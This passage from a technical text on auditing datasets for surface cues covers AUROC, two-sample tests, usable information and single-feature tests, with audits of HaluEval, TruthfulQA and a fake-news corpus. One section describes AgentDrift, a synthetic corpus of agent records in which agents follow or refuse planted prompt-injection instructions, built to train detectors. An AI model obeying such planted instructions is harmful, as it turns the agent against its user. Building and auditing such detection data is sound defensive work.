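AUROC is the probability that a random text from one class scores higher than a random text from the other, with a tie counting as half, so it doesn't need a cut-off. Suppose three unreliable derivations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three reliable ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The unreliable derivation scores higher in seven of the nine unreliable-reliable pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. With a cut-off of 0.5, the accuracy is four out of six. If every score were halved, all six derivations would fall below the cut-off and accuracy would drop to 50%, but the AUROC would still be 0.78.

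AUROC is also easier to interpret than accuracy when an auditor hasn't balanced the classes. On OpenBookQA, where one option in four is right, the classifier that Namjoo and colleagues trained reached an accuracy of 0.750, the same score it would get by calling every option wrong. Its AUROC was only 0.542, where 0.5 is chance.

An AUROC near 0.5 can hide a strong cue that affects few texts. Suppose 5% of the unreliable derivations contain a stray symbol that never appears in the reliable ones, and the sources are otherwise identical. An unreliable derivation then outranks a reliable one 5% of the time and ties with it the other 95%, which gives an AUROC of 0.05 + 0.95/2, or 0.525. A model could still identify the derivations containing the symbol with certainty, so the auditor should read the texts with the most extreme scores as well as check the AUROC.

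### Detectable differences and large differences

Testing whether two sets of data come from the same distribution is called a two-sample problem. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) studies a way to do this with a classifier. The auditor labels the texts by source, shuffles and splits them, trains a classifier, and compares its held-out accuracy with chance.

If the sources do not differ, each held-out answer is like a coin toss, with a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4. The average of *n* independent tosses has a variance of 1/(4*n*). For large *n*, accuracy therefore follows roughly a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√*n*). Dividing the excess over 1/2 by this standard deviation gives

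z = 2√*n* × (accuracy − 1/2)

Suppose a classifier gets 53% of its held-out texts right. With 1,000 texts, *z* is about 1.9, and guessing would do at least this well about 3% of the time. With 10,000 texts, *z* is 6, and guessing would do that well about once in a billion tries. The cue is equally weak in both cases, but the larger sample gives stronger evidence that it exists. A classifier with 80% accuracy on just 100 texts also has a *z* of 6, although its cue is far more useful to a model.

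| Held-out texts | Accuracy | z | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53% | 1.9 | 49.9% to 56.1% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 6.0 | 52.0% to 54.0% |
| 100 | 80% | 6.0 | 72% to 88% |

The interval is more useful than *z* for deciding what to do, because it shows how large the difference could plausibly be. On PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, Namjoo and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.509 with an interval from 0.501 to 0.515, so the difference was detectable but tiny. On RTE, a small inference dataset, the AUROC was 0.500, but with only 277 texts the interval ran from 0.435 to 0.571. The audit therefore could not rule out a cue several times as strong as the one in PIQA.

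Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the test's power, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a classifier whose true accuracy is 53%, 1,000 held-out texts give a power of about 60%, and about 2,400 are needed for 90%. An auditor can do this calculation before splitting the data, but every text she holds out to increase power leaves one fewer for training the classifier.

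The formula for *z* holds only if the held-out texts are independent. Suppose the 10,000 texts consist of 500 groups of 20 near-copies, and the classifier gives the same answer for every text in a group. Then there are only 500 independent results, and *z* falls from 6 to 1.3. To account for this, the auditor can use a *cluster bootstrap*. She draws whole groups at random, with replacement, until she has as many groups as she started with, then recomputes the score. She repeats this at least a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

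A *permutation test* gives a probability without assuming a normal distribution. Namjoo and colleagues randomly swapped the labels within each pair of answers and reran the whole audit, repeating this 10,000 times for most datasets. They then counted how often the shuffled data produced an AUROC at least as high as the real data did.

### Usable information

A correct guess counts the same toward accuracy whether it was made with 51% or 99% confidence. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) therefore bases its test on the predicted probabilities. Probabilities also make it possible to express a predictor's success as an amount of information.

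In information theory, the *entropy* of a label is the uncertainty about it, measured in bits. A label that is equally likely to be "reliable" or "unreliable" has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information, the classical measure of how much a text reveals about its label, is the amount by which reading the text lowers that entropy. But it places no limit on the reader's computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. In practice, somebody without the key can learn almost nothing from it.

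Xu and colleagues instead measure the information that a restricted family of predictors can use. They write the family as V and define

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here *Y* is the label and *X* is the text. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log₂ *p* that any predictor in the family can achieve, where *p* is the probability it assigns to the true label given the text. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that are not given the text. The difference is how much predictors in this family can reduce uncertainty about the label by using the text.

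In the toy corpus, an n-gram predictor with a window of three tokens can see whether a derivation contains "so we get". Without the text, the uncertainty is 1 bit. After seeing the phrase, the best prediction is 80% for one label and 20% for the other, which leaves

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits

The usable information is 1 − 0.722, or 0.278 bits. A logistic regression on single-word counts, which cannot isolate the phrase, could use only about 0.03 bits from the same derivations. When one family of predictors contains another and both can match the overall label frequencies without seeing the text, the larger family can use at least as much information as the smaller. Because the result depends on the family, the auditor has to report the predictor family along with the number.

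Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimate V-usable information by training one copy of a model on the texts and labels and another on the labels with an empty input. They also introduce a version for single examples, pointwise V-information (PVI), which is the log₂ probability the first model gives to the true label minus the log₂ probability the second gives to it.

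An unreliable derivation with "so we get" has a PVI of log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.5, or 0.678 bits. A reliable derivation with the same phrase has a PVI of log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5, or −1.322 bits. The second value is negative because the phrase suggests the wrong label, so the predictor gives the correct label a lower probability than it would without the text. Four fifths of the derivations have the higher PVI (unreliable ones with "so we get" and reliable ones with "so we have"), so the average is 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322, which is again 0.278 bits. An auditor can sort a corpus by PVI to see which examples have labels that a cue makes easiest to predict. The examples with the lowest PVI may be labelling errors, which is how Ethayarajh and colleagues found some in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

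The measure has practical advantages over accuracy. Usable information is zero when the text reveals nothing about the label, however unbalanced the classes are. Results in bits are also comparable across datasets and inputs, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the framework's key strength. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to compare a full text with a reduced one, and found that 50 potentially offensive words held most of the information that BERT could use in a hate-speech dataset. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies usable information to testing datasets, describes a conditional version that measures what remains after accounting for a known cue. In the toy corpus, it could show whether the derivations reveal their source in any way beyond "so we get".

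However, the estimates are sensitive to overfitting. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten rounds, the estimated information fell to its lowest point by the end, while test accuracy declined only slightly. The models began giving less probability to the correct labels well before they started choosing wrong ones. A low estimate can therefore reflect a badly trained predictor rather than a clean corpus. Weak predictors have an advantage here because the error bounds that Xu and colleagues derive are tighter for simpler families and larger datasets.

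### Finding the features responsible

After a positive result, the auditor can remove one feature at a time, refit the predictor and see how far the score falls. This can understate a feature's importance when it overlaps with another. On the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues used six features, including the number of negations in an answer and whether it began with one. All six together gave an AUROC of 0.715. Removing the opening-negation feature barely changed the score (0.714), while removing the negation count lowered it to 0.641. Removing both lowered it to 0.592. When only one was removed, the predictor could still get some of the same information from the other, so the auditor should also remove related features together.

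Sometimes no short list of features accounts for how well the sources can be separated. Verma deleted the 1,000 highest-weighted words from the fake-news corpus, and a classifier trained on the remaining text still had an F1 of 0.926 because the cue was spread over the publishers' whole style.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test that checks each feature separately and does not require training a model. Let *n* be the number of times a token appears, *p* the share of those appearances in one class, and *p*₀ the share expected if the token were unrelated to the class. Then

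z = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

Suppose "hence" appears 400 times in a corpus with two balanced classes, 240 of them in faulty solutions. Then *p* is 0.6, *p*₀ is 0.5 and the denominator is √(0.25/400), or 0.025, so *z* is 4. A word unrelated to the class would have a *z* this high about 3 times in 100,000.

That would be strong evidence if "hence" were the only word the auditor had tested. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI. Among that many unrelated words, chance would produce about one with a *z* of 4 or more. They therefore applied a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Their rate of 0.01 becomes 0.01/28,000, which requires a *z* of about 5, so the result for "hence" would not be significant. It would be significant if the auditor had tested only 100 words chosen in advance.

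Unlike a ranking by *p* alone, the test accounts for how common a word is. To reach a *z* of 5 with two balanced classes, a word that appears 100 times needs 75% of its appearances in one class, while a word that appears 10,000 times needs only 52.5%. In SNLI, the test flagged common words such as "for", "to" and "there", which lean only slightly towards one label but may still affect a model. When Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time, words with a high *z* for a label raised the probability of that label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with low-*z* words. They acknowledge that a single word is a very unnatural input, so the effect inside a full sentence may differ.

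They counted every appearance of a word separately, even within one example. This would overstate the evidence in generated data, where one derivation can repeat a phrase in every line. An auditor should instead count the texts that contain the word.

### Whether a single feature may predict the label

Gardner and colleagues also claim that no single feature should predict the label at all in a language-understanding task. They call a task that meets this condition a *competency problem*. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word appears more often in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can be sarcastic or follow a "not", and judges the whole sentence. A model that relies on the word has learned how often reviewers use it, which is different from understanding reviews.

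Their account of how such correlations arise also explains why collecting more data does not help. Suppose a writer starts from an unbiased stream of examples but discards a fraction *r* of those that combine a certain word with a negative label. The share of the word's appearances that have a positive label becomes 1/(2 − *r*), so discarding one in three raises it from 50% to 60%. The share stays at 60% however many examples the writer adds, while *z* keeps growing with √*n*.

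Some single features are legitimate evidence. A derivation that divides by zero is always faulty, yet the test would flag "÷ 0", and balancing that feature would require a builder to label some divisions by zero as correct. Gardner and colleagues concede a similar case from grammar. When a phrase with "of" follows "have" and a noun, it almost always belongs to the noun, so they do not count that pattern as an artefact. They also accept that a system built only to classify reviews accurately would benefit from using the word "amazing".

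Their condition is therefore best suited to tasks where the label depends on how the parts fit together. In the toy corpus, no wording should predict whether the arithmetic is right, so any phrase with a high *z* is a cue. In a corpus of unsafe computer code, a single dangerous command may be what the model should notice. The builder therefore has to decide which of the candidates the test lists belong to the intended mechanism. Passing the test is weak evidence that a corpus is clean, because the test cannot detect an exclusive-or of two cues.

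### Attributes that the builder recorded

Builders often know things about a text that it does not state, such as which generator, prompt or batch it came from. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method for checking such attributes. It scores each attribute on *utility* and *detectability*. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label. Detectability is how well a model can recover the attribute from the input, based on the mutual information between the model's predictions and the true values. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high, because a model cannot use a batch number that leaves no trace in the text, and a batch number unrelated to the label would not help it predict the label.

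Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to 25,331 images of skin lesions that doctors had diagnosed as malignant or benign. The year of collection had a utility of 0.052 and a detectability of 0.862, while the original image height had a utility of 0.050 and a detectability of 0.887. Skin colour was moderately detectable, at 0.424, but had a utility of 0.000. The high detectability of height is surprising because they had resized all the images to the same dimensions. They suggest that height and year stand in for the type of camera or the clinic, which leave other traces in an image.

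A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret on its own. To estimate how much harm it could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and set how strongly it correlated with the diagnosis. They trained a classifier and tested it on images with the correlation reversed. For a mark with about the same utility as the year or the height, AUROC fell by roughly 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, because the mark was fully detectable and the test images were as misleading as possible.

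Measuring detectability requires care when the builder chooses the label first and then generates a text to match. A model might recover the attribute indirectly, by solving the task and inferring the attribute from the answer. G-AUDIT deals with this by training a separate attribute predictor for each label. That does not work if each label has only one source, as in the toy corpus. Each predictor's data would come from a single generator, so it could always give the correct source without using the text, and detectability would look perfect even if the derivations were indistinguishable. The ordinary source test is better for such a corpus.

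An attribute that scores highly on both axes is not necessarily a cue. Drenkow and colleagues point out that a feature with a real causal role in the task would also score highly, so someone who knows the subject has to judge the results. G-AUDIT therefore has the same limitation as the single-feature test.

### Many tests and scores below chance

Trying several predictors also raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tries 20 independent predictors on a clean corpus, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Predictors that share the same texts are not fully independent, so the real figure is usually lower, but still well above 5%. She can apply a Bonferroni correction, or she can explore freely on one part of the corpus and test only the best predictor on texts she has not yet used. The second approach leaves less data for each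 step but lets her investigate patterns she did not expect.

An AUROC below 0.5 means the predictor tends to rank the two classes in the wrong order. A value slightly below 0.5 is usually noise. When Namjoo and colleagues shuffled the labels, each dataset's average AUROC was between 0.493 and 0.500, and single shuffles varied more widely.

A score far below 0.5 needs another explanation, because a predictor without any information would not be wrong so consistently. The auditor may have swapped the labels by accident or put paired answers on opposite sides of the split. A cue may also point one way in the training texts and the other way in the test texts. Namjoo and colleagues deliberately created this situation by writing 131 pairs of answers in which the false answers had the surface features typical of true answers in TruthfulQA. Their six-feature classifier, trained on TruthfulQA, chose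 the wrong answer in every pair, so it had clearly learned a cue.

An auditor should decide before the test whether scores below 0.5 will count as evidence that the sources can be separated. If she reverses a predictor's ranking only after seeing a below-chance score, such as Xin's on code questions, she gives herself two chances of a false alarm. When a score falls below 0.5, she should check the labels and the split before repeating the test on new texts.

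## What audits of existing corpora have found

Namjoo and colleagues' audit of 14 public benchmarks gives a rough idea of how common surface cues are. Their logistic regression used word count, the two negation features, average word length, word variety and the frequency of hedges like "might". It received only part of each example, such as an answer without its question.

| Benchmark | Task | AUROC |
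|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Spotting made-up answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Spotting made-up medical answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing between a true and a false answer | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Inference | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Inference | 0.591 |
| MultiRC | Multiple choice | 0.588 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Spotting made-up statements | 0.580 |
| FEVER | Fact checking | 0.578 |
| Adversarial NLI | Inference | 0.559 |
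| VitaminC | Fact checking | 0.550 |
| OpenBookQA | Multiple choice | 0.542 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Multiple choice | 0.509 |
| RTE | Inference | 0.500 |

Every benchmark except RTE scored detectably above chance, though many of the differences were small. A language model wrote the false answers in the two highest-scoring benchmarks, but two cases are too few to establish a rule. The low scores do not show that the other benchmarks are free of shortcuts. The six features reached only 0.591 on SNLI, although work with hypothesis-only models in 2018 had found strong cues in its wording.

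### The length gap in HaluEval

HaluEval QA has 10,000 questions, each with a correct answer and a false one that a model made up, called a hallucinated answer. The correct answers average 2.3 words and the hallucinated ones 11.2.

The six-feature predictor classified 94.4% of these HaluEval answers correctly. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the features for length and word variety, its AUROC fell from 0.973 to 0.544. Removing the features for negation or hedging had almost no effect. A hallucination detector could score very well on HaluEval by treating long answers as false, and a model trained on these pairs could learn to give short answers instead of accurate ones.

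The gap also appears in HaluBench, a 2024 benchmark that takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA with their original labels. On the copied examples, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.971. Namjoo and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Janiak and colleagues with first documenting the gap, so HaluBench's builders may not have known about it. A good score on HaluBench does little to confirm a good score on HaluEval, because a detector that relies on length would also do well on the copied two thirds of HaluBench.

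In MedHallu, word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.710, compared with 0.821 for all six features, so length is only part of the problem. Making the true and false answers equally long would still leave differences in style between the human-written conclusions and the model-generated false ones.

### Whether negation in TruthfulQA is a flaw

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people may answer by repeating a false belief. One asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The true answer is that they pass through your digestive system, and the false one is that watermelons grow in your stomach. The current version has 790 questions with one true and one false answer each. Its makers released this version in 2025, after other researchers had beaten the multiple-choice original with tricks such as picking the odd one out. That trick doesn't work with only two options, but the six features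 still classified 68.9% of the answers correctly.

Most of that success comes from negation. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, "not" in 96 and 38, and "nothing" in 61 and 0. About a quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

This pattern has an innocent explanation, because some answers need a negation to be true. If a question asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the correct answer has to deny it, and deleting the negation would make the answer false. Namjoo and colleagues accept that a negative answer is often appropriate in TruthfulQA, but they argue that in a general test of truthfulness, the form of an answer should not reveal so much about whether it is correct.

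Their argument is convincing if the aim is to measure or teach knowledge of what is true. "No" is usually right in TruthfulQA because its makers collected popular false beliefs. "Yes" would usually be right if they had collected surprising facts that people doubt. A model that has learned to deny whatever a question suggests has learned how the questions were chosen, and it would get those surprising facts wrong. Negation is therefore a cue by the definition used here, even though each negative answer is correct. In a tool that is only asked about popular myths, negation would be useful evidence that an answer is correct.

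Namjoo and colleagues also tested the predictor on 131 pairs of answers to open-ended questions on neutral topics, such as food and anatomy. A language model wrote the answers, and the researchers checked them. After training on TruthfulQA, the six-feature predictor chose the true answer in 59.5% of the pairs. Guessing would do that well about 2% of the time, so the features may carry a little information elsewhere, but much less than they do in TruthfulQA. The innocent explanation also accounts only for negation, and the predictor still beat chance on TruthfulQA without either negation feature. There is no comparable explanation for differences in length or hedging.

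Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a stronger predictor, a small language model fine-tuned on the answer options without the questions, reached 83% on a revised TruthfulQA. This result does not settle how much of the benchmark depends on cues. The model could have used subtler cues than the six features capture, but it could also have used factual knowledge that applies without the question, such as the fact that watermelons do not grow in stomachs.

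### Repeated phrases in synthetic agent records

In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) audited a corpus they had generated themselves. It contains 12,536 records of AI agents at work. These agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email search. In some records, an attacker has planted instructions in the material the agent reads. The corpus is for training detectors to recognise when an agent has followed such instructions.

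Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all the records, so a detector cannot tell the categories apart by recognising different models. However, Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a different prompt for each category, and each prompt left its own traces in the text.

Of the 7,036 passages with planted instructions, 99.7% are unique, so a search for exact duplicates would find almost nothing. Yet 25.0% contain the string "compliance review ext audit", and 28.9% contain the same invented web domain. Every other domain appears in less than 2%. Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute the repetition to the single worked example in each prompt and to the generator's tendency to reuse a pattern. A detector that memorised the domain could identify more than a quarter of the planted passages without using any information about the agent's behaviour.

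Pinjari and Saint-Germain had expected detectors to look for suspicious words, so they included two kinds of record to defeat that method. In 1,500 records, the agent reads planted instructions and refuses to follow them. Another 1,500 are *hard negatives*, harmless records with content that looks suspicious, such as a genuine request to forward a report to the company's own auditors. They then counted how many records of each kind contained at least one of 26 suspicious terms, including "transfer" and "audit".

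| Kind of record | Number | Contain a suspicious term |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,000 | 23.9% |
| Agent followed planted instructions | 5,536 | 71.0% |
| Agent refused planted instructions | 1,500 | 94.7% |
| Hard negative | 1,500 | 97.3% |

If the corpus had only the first two kinds of record, a detector that flags every record containing one of these terms would be right 73% of the time, compared with 58% for always giving the more common answer. The added records remove nearly all of this advantage. On the full corpus, the detector is right 57% of the time, compared with 56% for always answering "not followed".

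But the hard negatives introduced new cues. A sum of $5,000 appears in 75.3% of them, and 75.9% mention an audit address at the user's own company. A detector could learn to treat "$5,000" as a sign that a record is harmless, and then classify many of the hard negatives correctly without relying on the agent's actions.

### A cue from the order of computing jobs

The strongest cue that Pinjari and Saint-Germain found came from how they ran the generator. Each record involves a fictional user with a name, an employer and a few contacts. The plan was to create 50 of these personas for each of the five fields of work and share them across all kinds of record. But the jobs that generated the different kinds of record started at the same time, and in four fields many jobs created their own personas before a shared list existed. The corpus has 1,141 personas, and most of those in the four fields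 occur in only one kind of record.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured the damage with a lookup table instead of a trained model. For each test record, they found the same persona in the training data and predicted whichever kind of record it appeared in most often. The lookup correctly identified whether the agent had followed planted instructions in 86.1% of test records, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the more common answer. The email records are a natural comparison because the email jobs started late enough to share one list of personas. The lookup was right for only 47.7% of those records, compared with between 93.3% and 98.2% in the other four fields.

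They also trained a logistic regression on six features, including the number of steps, the number of suspicious terms and whether a message went to an address outside the user's contacts and company. It detected 55.4% of the records in which the agent had followed planted instructions, and its AUROC was 0.734. It detected 88.0% of those in which every later step served the attacker, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent went astray for a step or two and then recovered.

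Pinjari and Saint-Germain conclude from the missed records that keyword shortcuts cannot succeed on the corpus. That is reasonable for these six features, but an even simpler rule, looking up the persona, does far better. The regression missed that cue because none of its features identified the user. Its most useful features are also partly legitimate signals, since a detector should notice when private data leaves the company.

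Having a language model review the records could not replace measuring them. The model that had written the corpus rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives when it reviewed them, often because they contained suspicious content. It had relied on the surface features that these records were meant to make useless. Pinjari and Saint-Germain manually checked 1,200 records and found every step correctly labelled in 99.6% of them.

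### Publishers standing in for true and false

A human-written corpus can have the same structure as a corpus with two generators. ISOT, the fake-news corpus that Verma audited, contains 21,417 real articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The real articles therefore all share a house style that the fake ones lack.

Some of the cues are easy to find. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Each article also has a subject label, and the two labels used for real articles never occur among the fake ones. A classifier given only this label made no mistakes.

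Verma removed the labels, the agency's name and the duplicates, but the task remained easy. A classifier trained on 543 articles, 2% of the training set, reached an F1 of 0.933. A classifier given only the headlines reached 0.927. These scores are suspicious because few people could learn to tell true reports from false ones after reading 543 examples, let alone from headlines.

The words with the largest weights show that the classifier had instead learned the habits of the sources. "Said" and the names of weekdays indicated real articles, because Reuters routinely attributes and dates its statements. "Video", "featured image" and "Getty Images" indicated fake ones, because the outlets that published them use embedded media and picture credits on their websites.

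Deleting such words does not remove the cue, because many others carry the same information. Suppose 2,500 words each appear in 52% of one group's articles and 48% of the other's, independently of one another. A single word identifies the group 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. But articles contain an average of 1,300 of the words in the first group and 1,200 in the second, with a standard deviation of about 25, so a classifier with a threshold of 1,250 is right 97.7% of the time. Deleting 1,000 of the words lowers the averages to 780 and 720 and the standard deviation to about 19, and a classifier with a threshold of 750 is still right 94% of the time.

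Verma's results follow a similar pattern, although real words are neither independent nor equally informative. F1 fell from 0.981 to 0.960 after he deleted the 100 highest-weighted words, and to 0.926 after he deleted 1,000. A builder would have to rewrite the articles or choose different publishers to remove the difference.

### What the fake-news classifiers could do elsewhere

Verma next tested whether the classifiers had learned anything about truth that would carry over to other articles. He trained them on some subjects and tested them on others. The best linear classifier's F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807, but this exaggerates the loss, since only 12% of the new test articles were fake, compared with 46% before. With the original proportion restored, F1 was 0.943. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones without a cut-off, fell from 0.9995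 to 0.9475. Splitting the articles by date instead made almost no difference, presumably because the publishers kept the same style throughout.

The classifiers failed when Verma tested them on LIAR, a separate collection of political statements with fact-checkers' verdicts. Their AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was as accurate as calling every statement true. However, LIAR's statements average 18 words, while ISOT's articles average 415. Because both the format and the sources changed, this test cannot show how much each contributed to the failure.

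One of the three was DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that Verma fine-tuned to see whether a more capable model would rely less on publishers' style. It scored an F1 of 0.9993 on the ordinary test but did worse than the linear classifier on new subjects, with an average precision of 0.871 compared with 0.9475. Over five training runs, DistilBERT's mean score on new subjects was 0.861 and its best was 0.923.

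Verma's usual check during training did not reveal that DistilBERT would perform poorly on new subjects. The model's F1 was 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training subjects but 0.259 on the new subjects, where it classified nearly every article as fake. A better cut-off would have raised F1 on the new subjects to 0.802, but a builder could not choose one without labelled articles on those subjects.

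Verma concludes that the larger model, DistilBERT, used its extra capacity to exploit the cue more precisely. The result fits that explanation, though he tested only one larger model and did not tune its training. DistilBERT also received punctuation and digits, which he had removed from the linear classifier's input. He argues that this could only have helped DistilBERT, but punctuation habits also differ between publishers, so the richer input may have given it more cues to rely on.

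Other misinformation detectors are vulnerable to similar cues. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) selected training examples so that, for instance, most false items had a negative tone and most true ones a positive tone, then reversed the pairing in the test. On Pheme, a dataset of rumours, a detector built on the language model DeBERTa scored 31.0%, against 89.7% when trained on a random selection of the same size. On some of the 16 datasets, the change had little or no effect. Because Wan and colleagues created these pairings themselves, the results show how readily a detector picks up such a cue, but not how strong the cue is in the original datasets.

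### Dates in tests of membership inference

Differences in date, like differences in publisher, can separate two collections. Membership inference is the task of working out whether a text was in a model's training data. To test a method for this, researchers need texts the model trained on and texts it did not. A convenient source of the latter is text written after the model's training ended, but such text mentions later years and events.

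In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr built simple classifiers that used only the texts, without access to the model whose training data was in question. These blind classifiers did better than the best membership-inference methods on eight published test sets. Like the hypothesis-only models of 2018, they lacked something the task was supposed to require, in this case access to the model.

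A high score on these test sets is not evidence that a method can detect membership, since the blind classifiers can score higher without access to the model. Their success does not prove, however, that the other methods relied on dates. A fair test would need both groups of texts to come from the same distribution, for example by setting aside a random part of the data before training.

### How small a difference between sources can be

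The sources in these audits differed in obvious ways, such as publisher, prompt or date. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) examined how similar two models can be before a classifier can no longer tell their texts apart. They had each base model continue many web pages from the first 50 characters.

One audit first tested whether classifiers could identify which of six public models had generated a text. The models were about the same size and came from different developers. Guessing would be correct 16.7% of the time, compared with 49.2% for a logistic regression on token counts and 85.0% for a classifier built on DeBERTa. The token counts reflected how each developer had prepared its training data. Heading symbols indicated Mistral, pieces of Chinese characters indicated Qwen2, and "XXXX", which often masks a telephone number or email address,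 indicated Sarashina2.

Suzuki and colleagues then trained their own models on the same data, changing one thing at a time. In each comparison, a classifier chose among three models, so chance accuracy was 33.3%.

| What differed between the models | Token counts | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Size (0.5, 1 or 3 billion parameters) | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) | 39.4% | 49.4% |
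| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Random seed (starting weights and order of the data) | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Starting weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% |

Both classifiers beat chance every time, even when the models differed only in their random starting weights. The order of the training data seems to affect word frequencies more than the starting weights do. Token counts identified the models about as well when Suzuki and colleagues varied only the order as when they varied both.

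DeBERTa separates models much better by size than by random seed, but a classifier that uses only token counts separates them better by seed. An auditor who relied on token counts alone would therefore have misjudged which differences matter most. Models of different sizes apparently differ in how they combine words, which counts of single tokens don't capture. Changing the seed mostly changes how often each token appears, so the simpler classifier separates seeds nearly as well as DeBERTa does.

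Finding these faint traces takes a lot of text. For the six public models, the classifiers' accuracy kept rising as Suzuki and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to a million texts per model. They also used a million texts per model to train the classifiers in the comparison of sizes. An audit of a few thousand examples could easily miss such a difference, though a model trained on a much larger corpus might still learn it.

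Using two copies of the same model would therefore not guarantee that the toy corpus builder's derivations are indistinguishable. If the reliable and unreliable generators came from separate training runs, their wording could differ slightly even with the same data and settings. She could avoid that difference by having a single model write both the correct and the faulty derivations, but she would still need to check what differences her two prompts had introduced.

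## How a model learns the cue instead of the intended mechanism

Training tends to favour a cue in the data over the intended mechanism because a simple rule based on the cue lowers the model's errors early, leaving fewer errors for the harder mechanism to correct. A model could in principle ignore the cue and learn the intended mechanism.

### How much a cue leaves to learn

Training adjusts a model to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how badly it predicts the training labels. For a classifier, the loss is usually the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the true label. The definition of usable information uses the same quantity.

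Suppose we train a model on the toy corpus to label derivations as reliable or unreliable. Before training, the model gives each label a probability of about 50%, so its loss is 1 bit per label. A model that checked every addition could reduce the loss to zero. Once the model relies on "so we get", its loss is 0.72 bits, so learning to check the arithmetic can then reduce the loss by at most 0.72 bits.

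| How often the cue is right | Loss the cue removes | Loss left for the intended mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 95% | 0.71 bits | 0.29 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

If a cue is always right, a model that has learned it cannot lower its loss further by also learning the arithmetic. If the cue is right 99% of the time, 10,000 derivations include 100 exceptions, and each has a loss of 6.6 bits because the model gives the true label a probability of only 1%. Together these exceptions account for 82% of the remaining loss. A large model can remove that loss by memorising them, still without learning the arithmetic.

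### Why the model learns the cue first

Training changes each of the model's weights according to the *gradient*, which measures how much a small change in that weight would alter the loss. An example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so examples the model already classifies correctly and confidently contribute little.

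At the start of training, *p* is 0.5, and every derivation in the toy corpus contributes 0.5. Checking the arithmetic would give the right label every time, so all these contributions favour it. Once the model has learned the phrase, the 80% of derivations that follow the pattern contribute 0.2 each, and the exceptions contribute 0.8. The average contribution in favour of checking the arithmetic is then

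0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

If the cue is right 99% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.02, or 4% of the starting value. Common training algorithms rescale small gradients, so learning does not slow down in exact proportion.

If both rules were equally easy to learn, the model would learn to check the arithmetic. At the start of training, the contributions in favour of the phrase average only 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.3, because the exceptions count against it. But the model can use the phrase once it recognises three words, while it has to learn to add before checking can lower the loss at all. By the time it can add, its reliance on the phrase has already weakened the training signal for checking.

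Neural networks tend to rely on simple patterns in their training data, which is called *simplicity bias*. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label, but the networks relied on the digit alone, and their accuracy fell to about chance when the researchers shuffled the digits across the images. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, found that during training, networks use simple statistics of the data, such as averages, before more complex ones.

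### Cues of the same strength can do different amounts of harm

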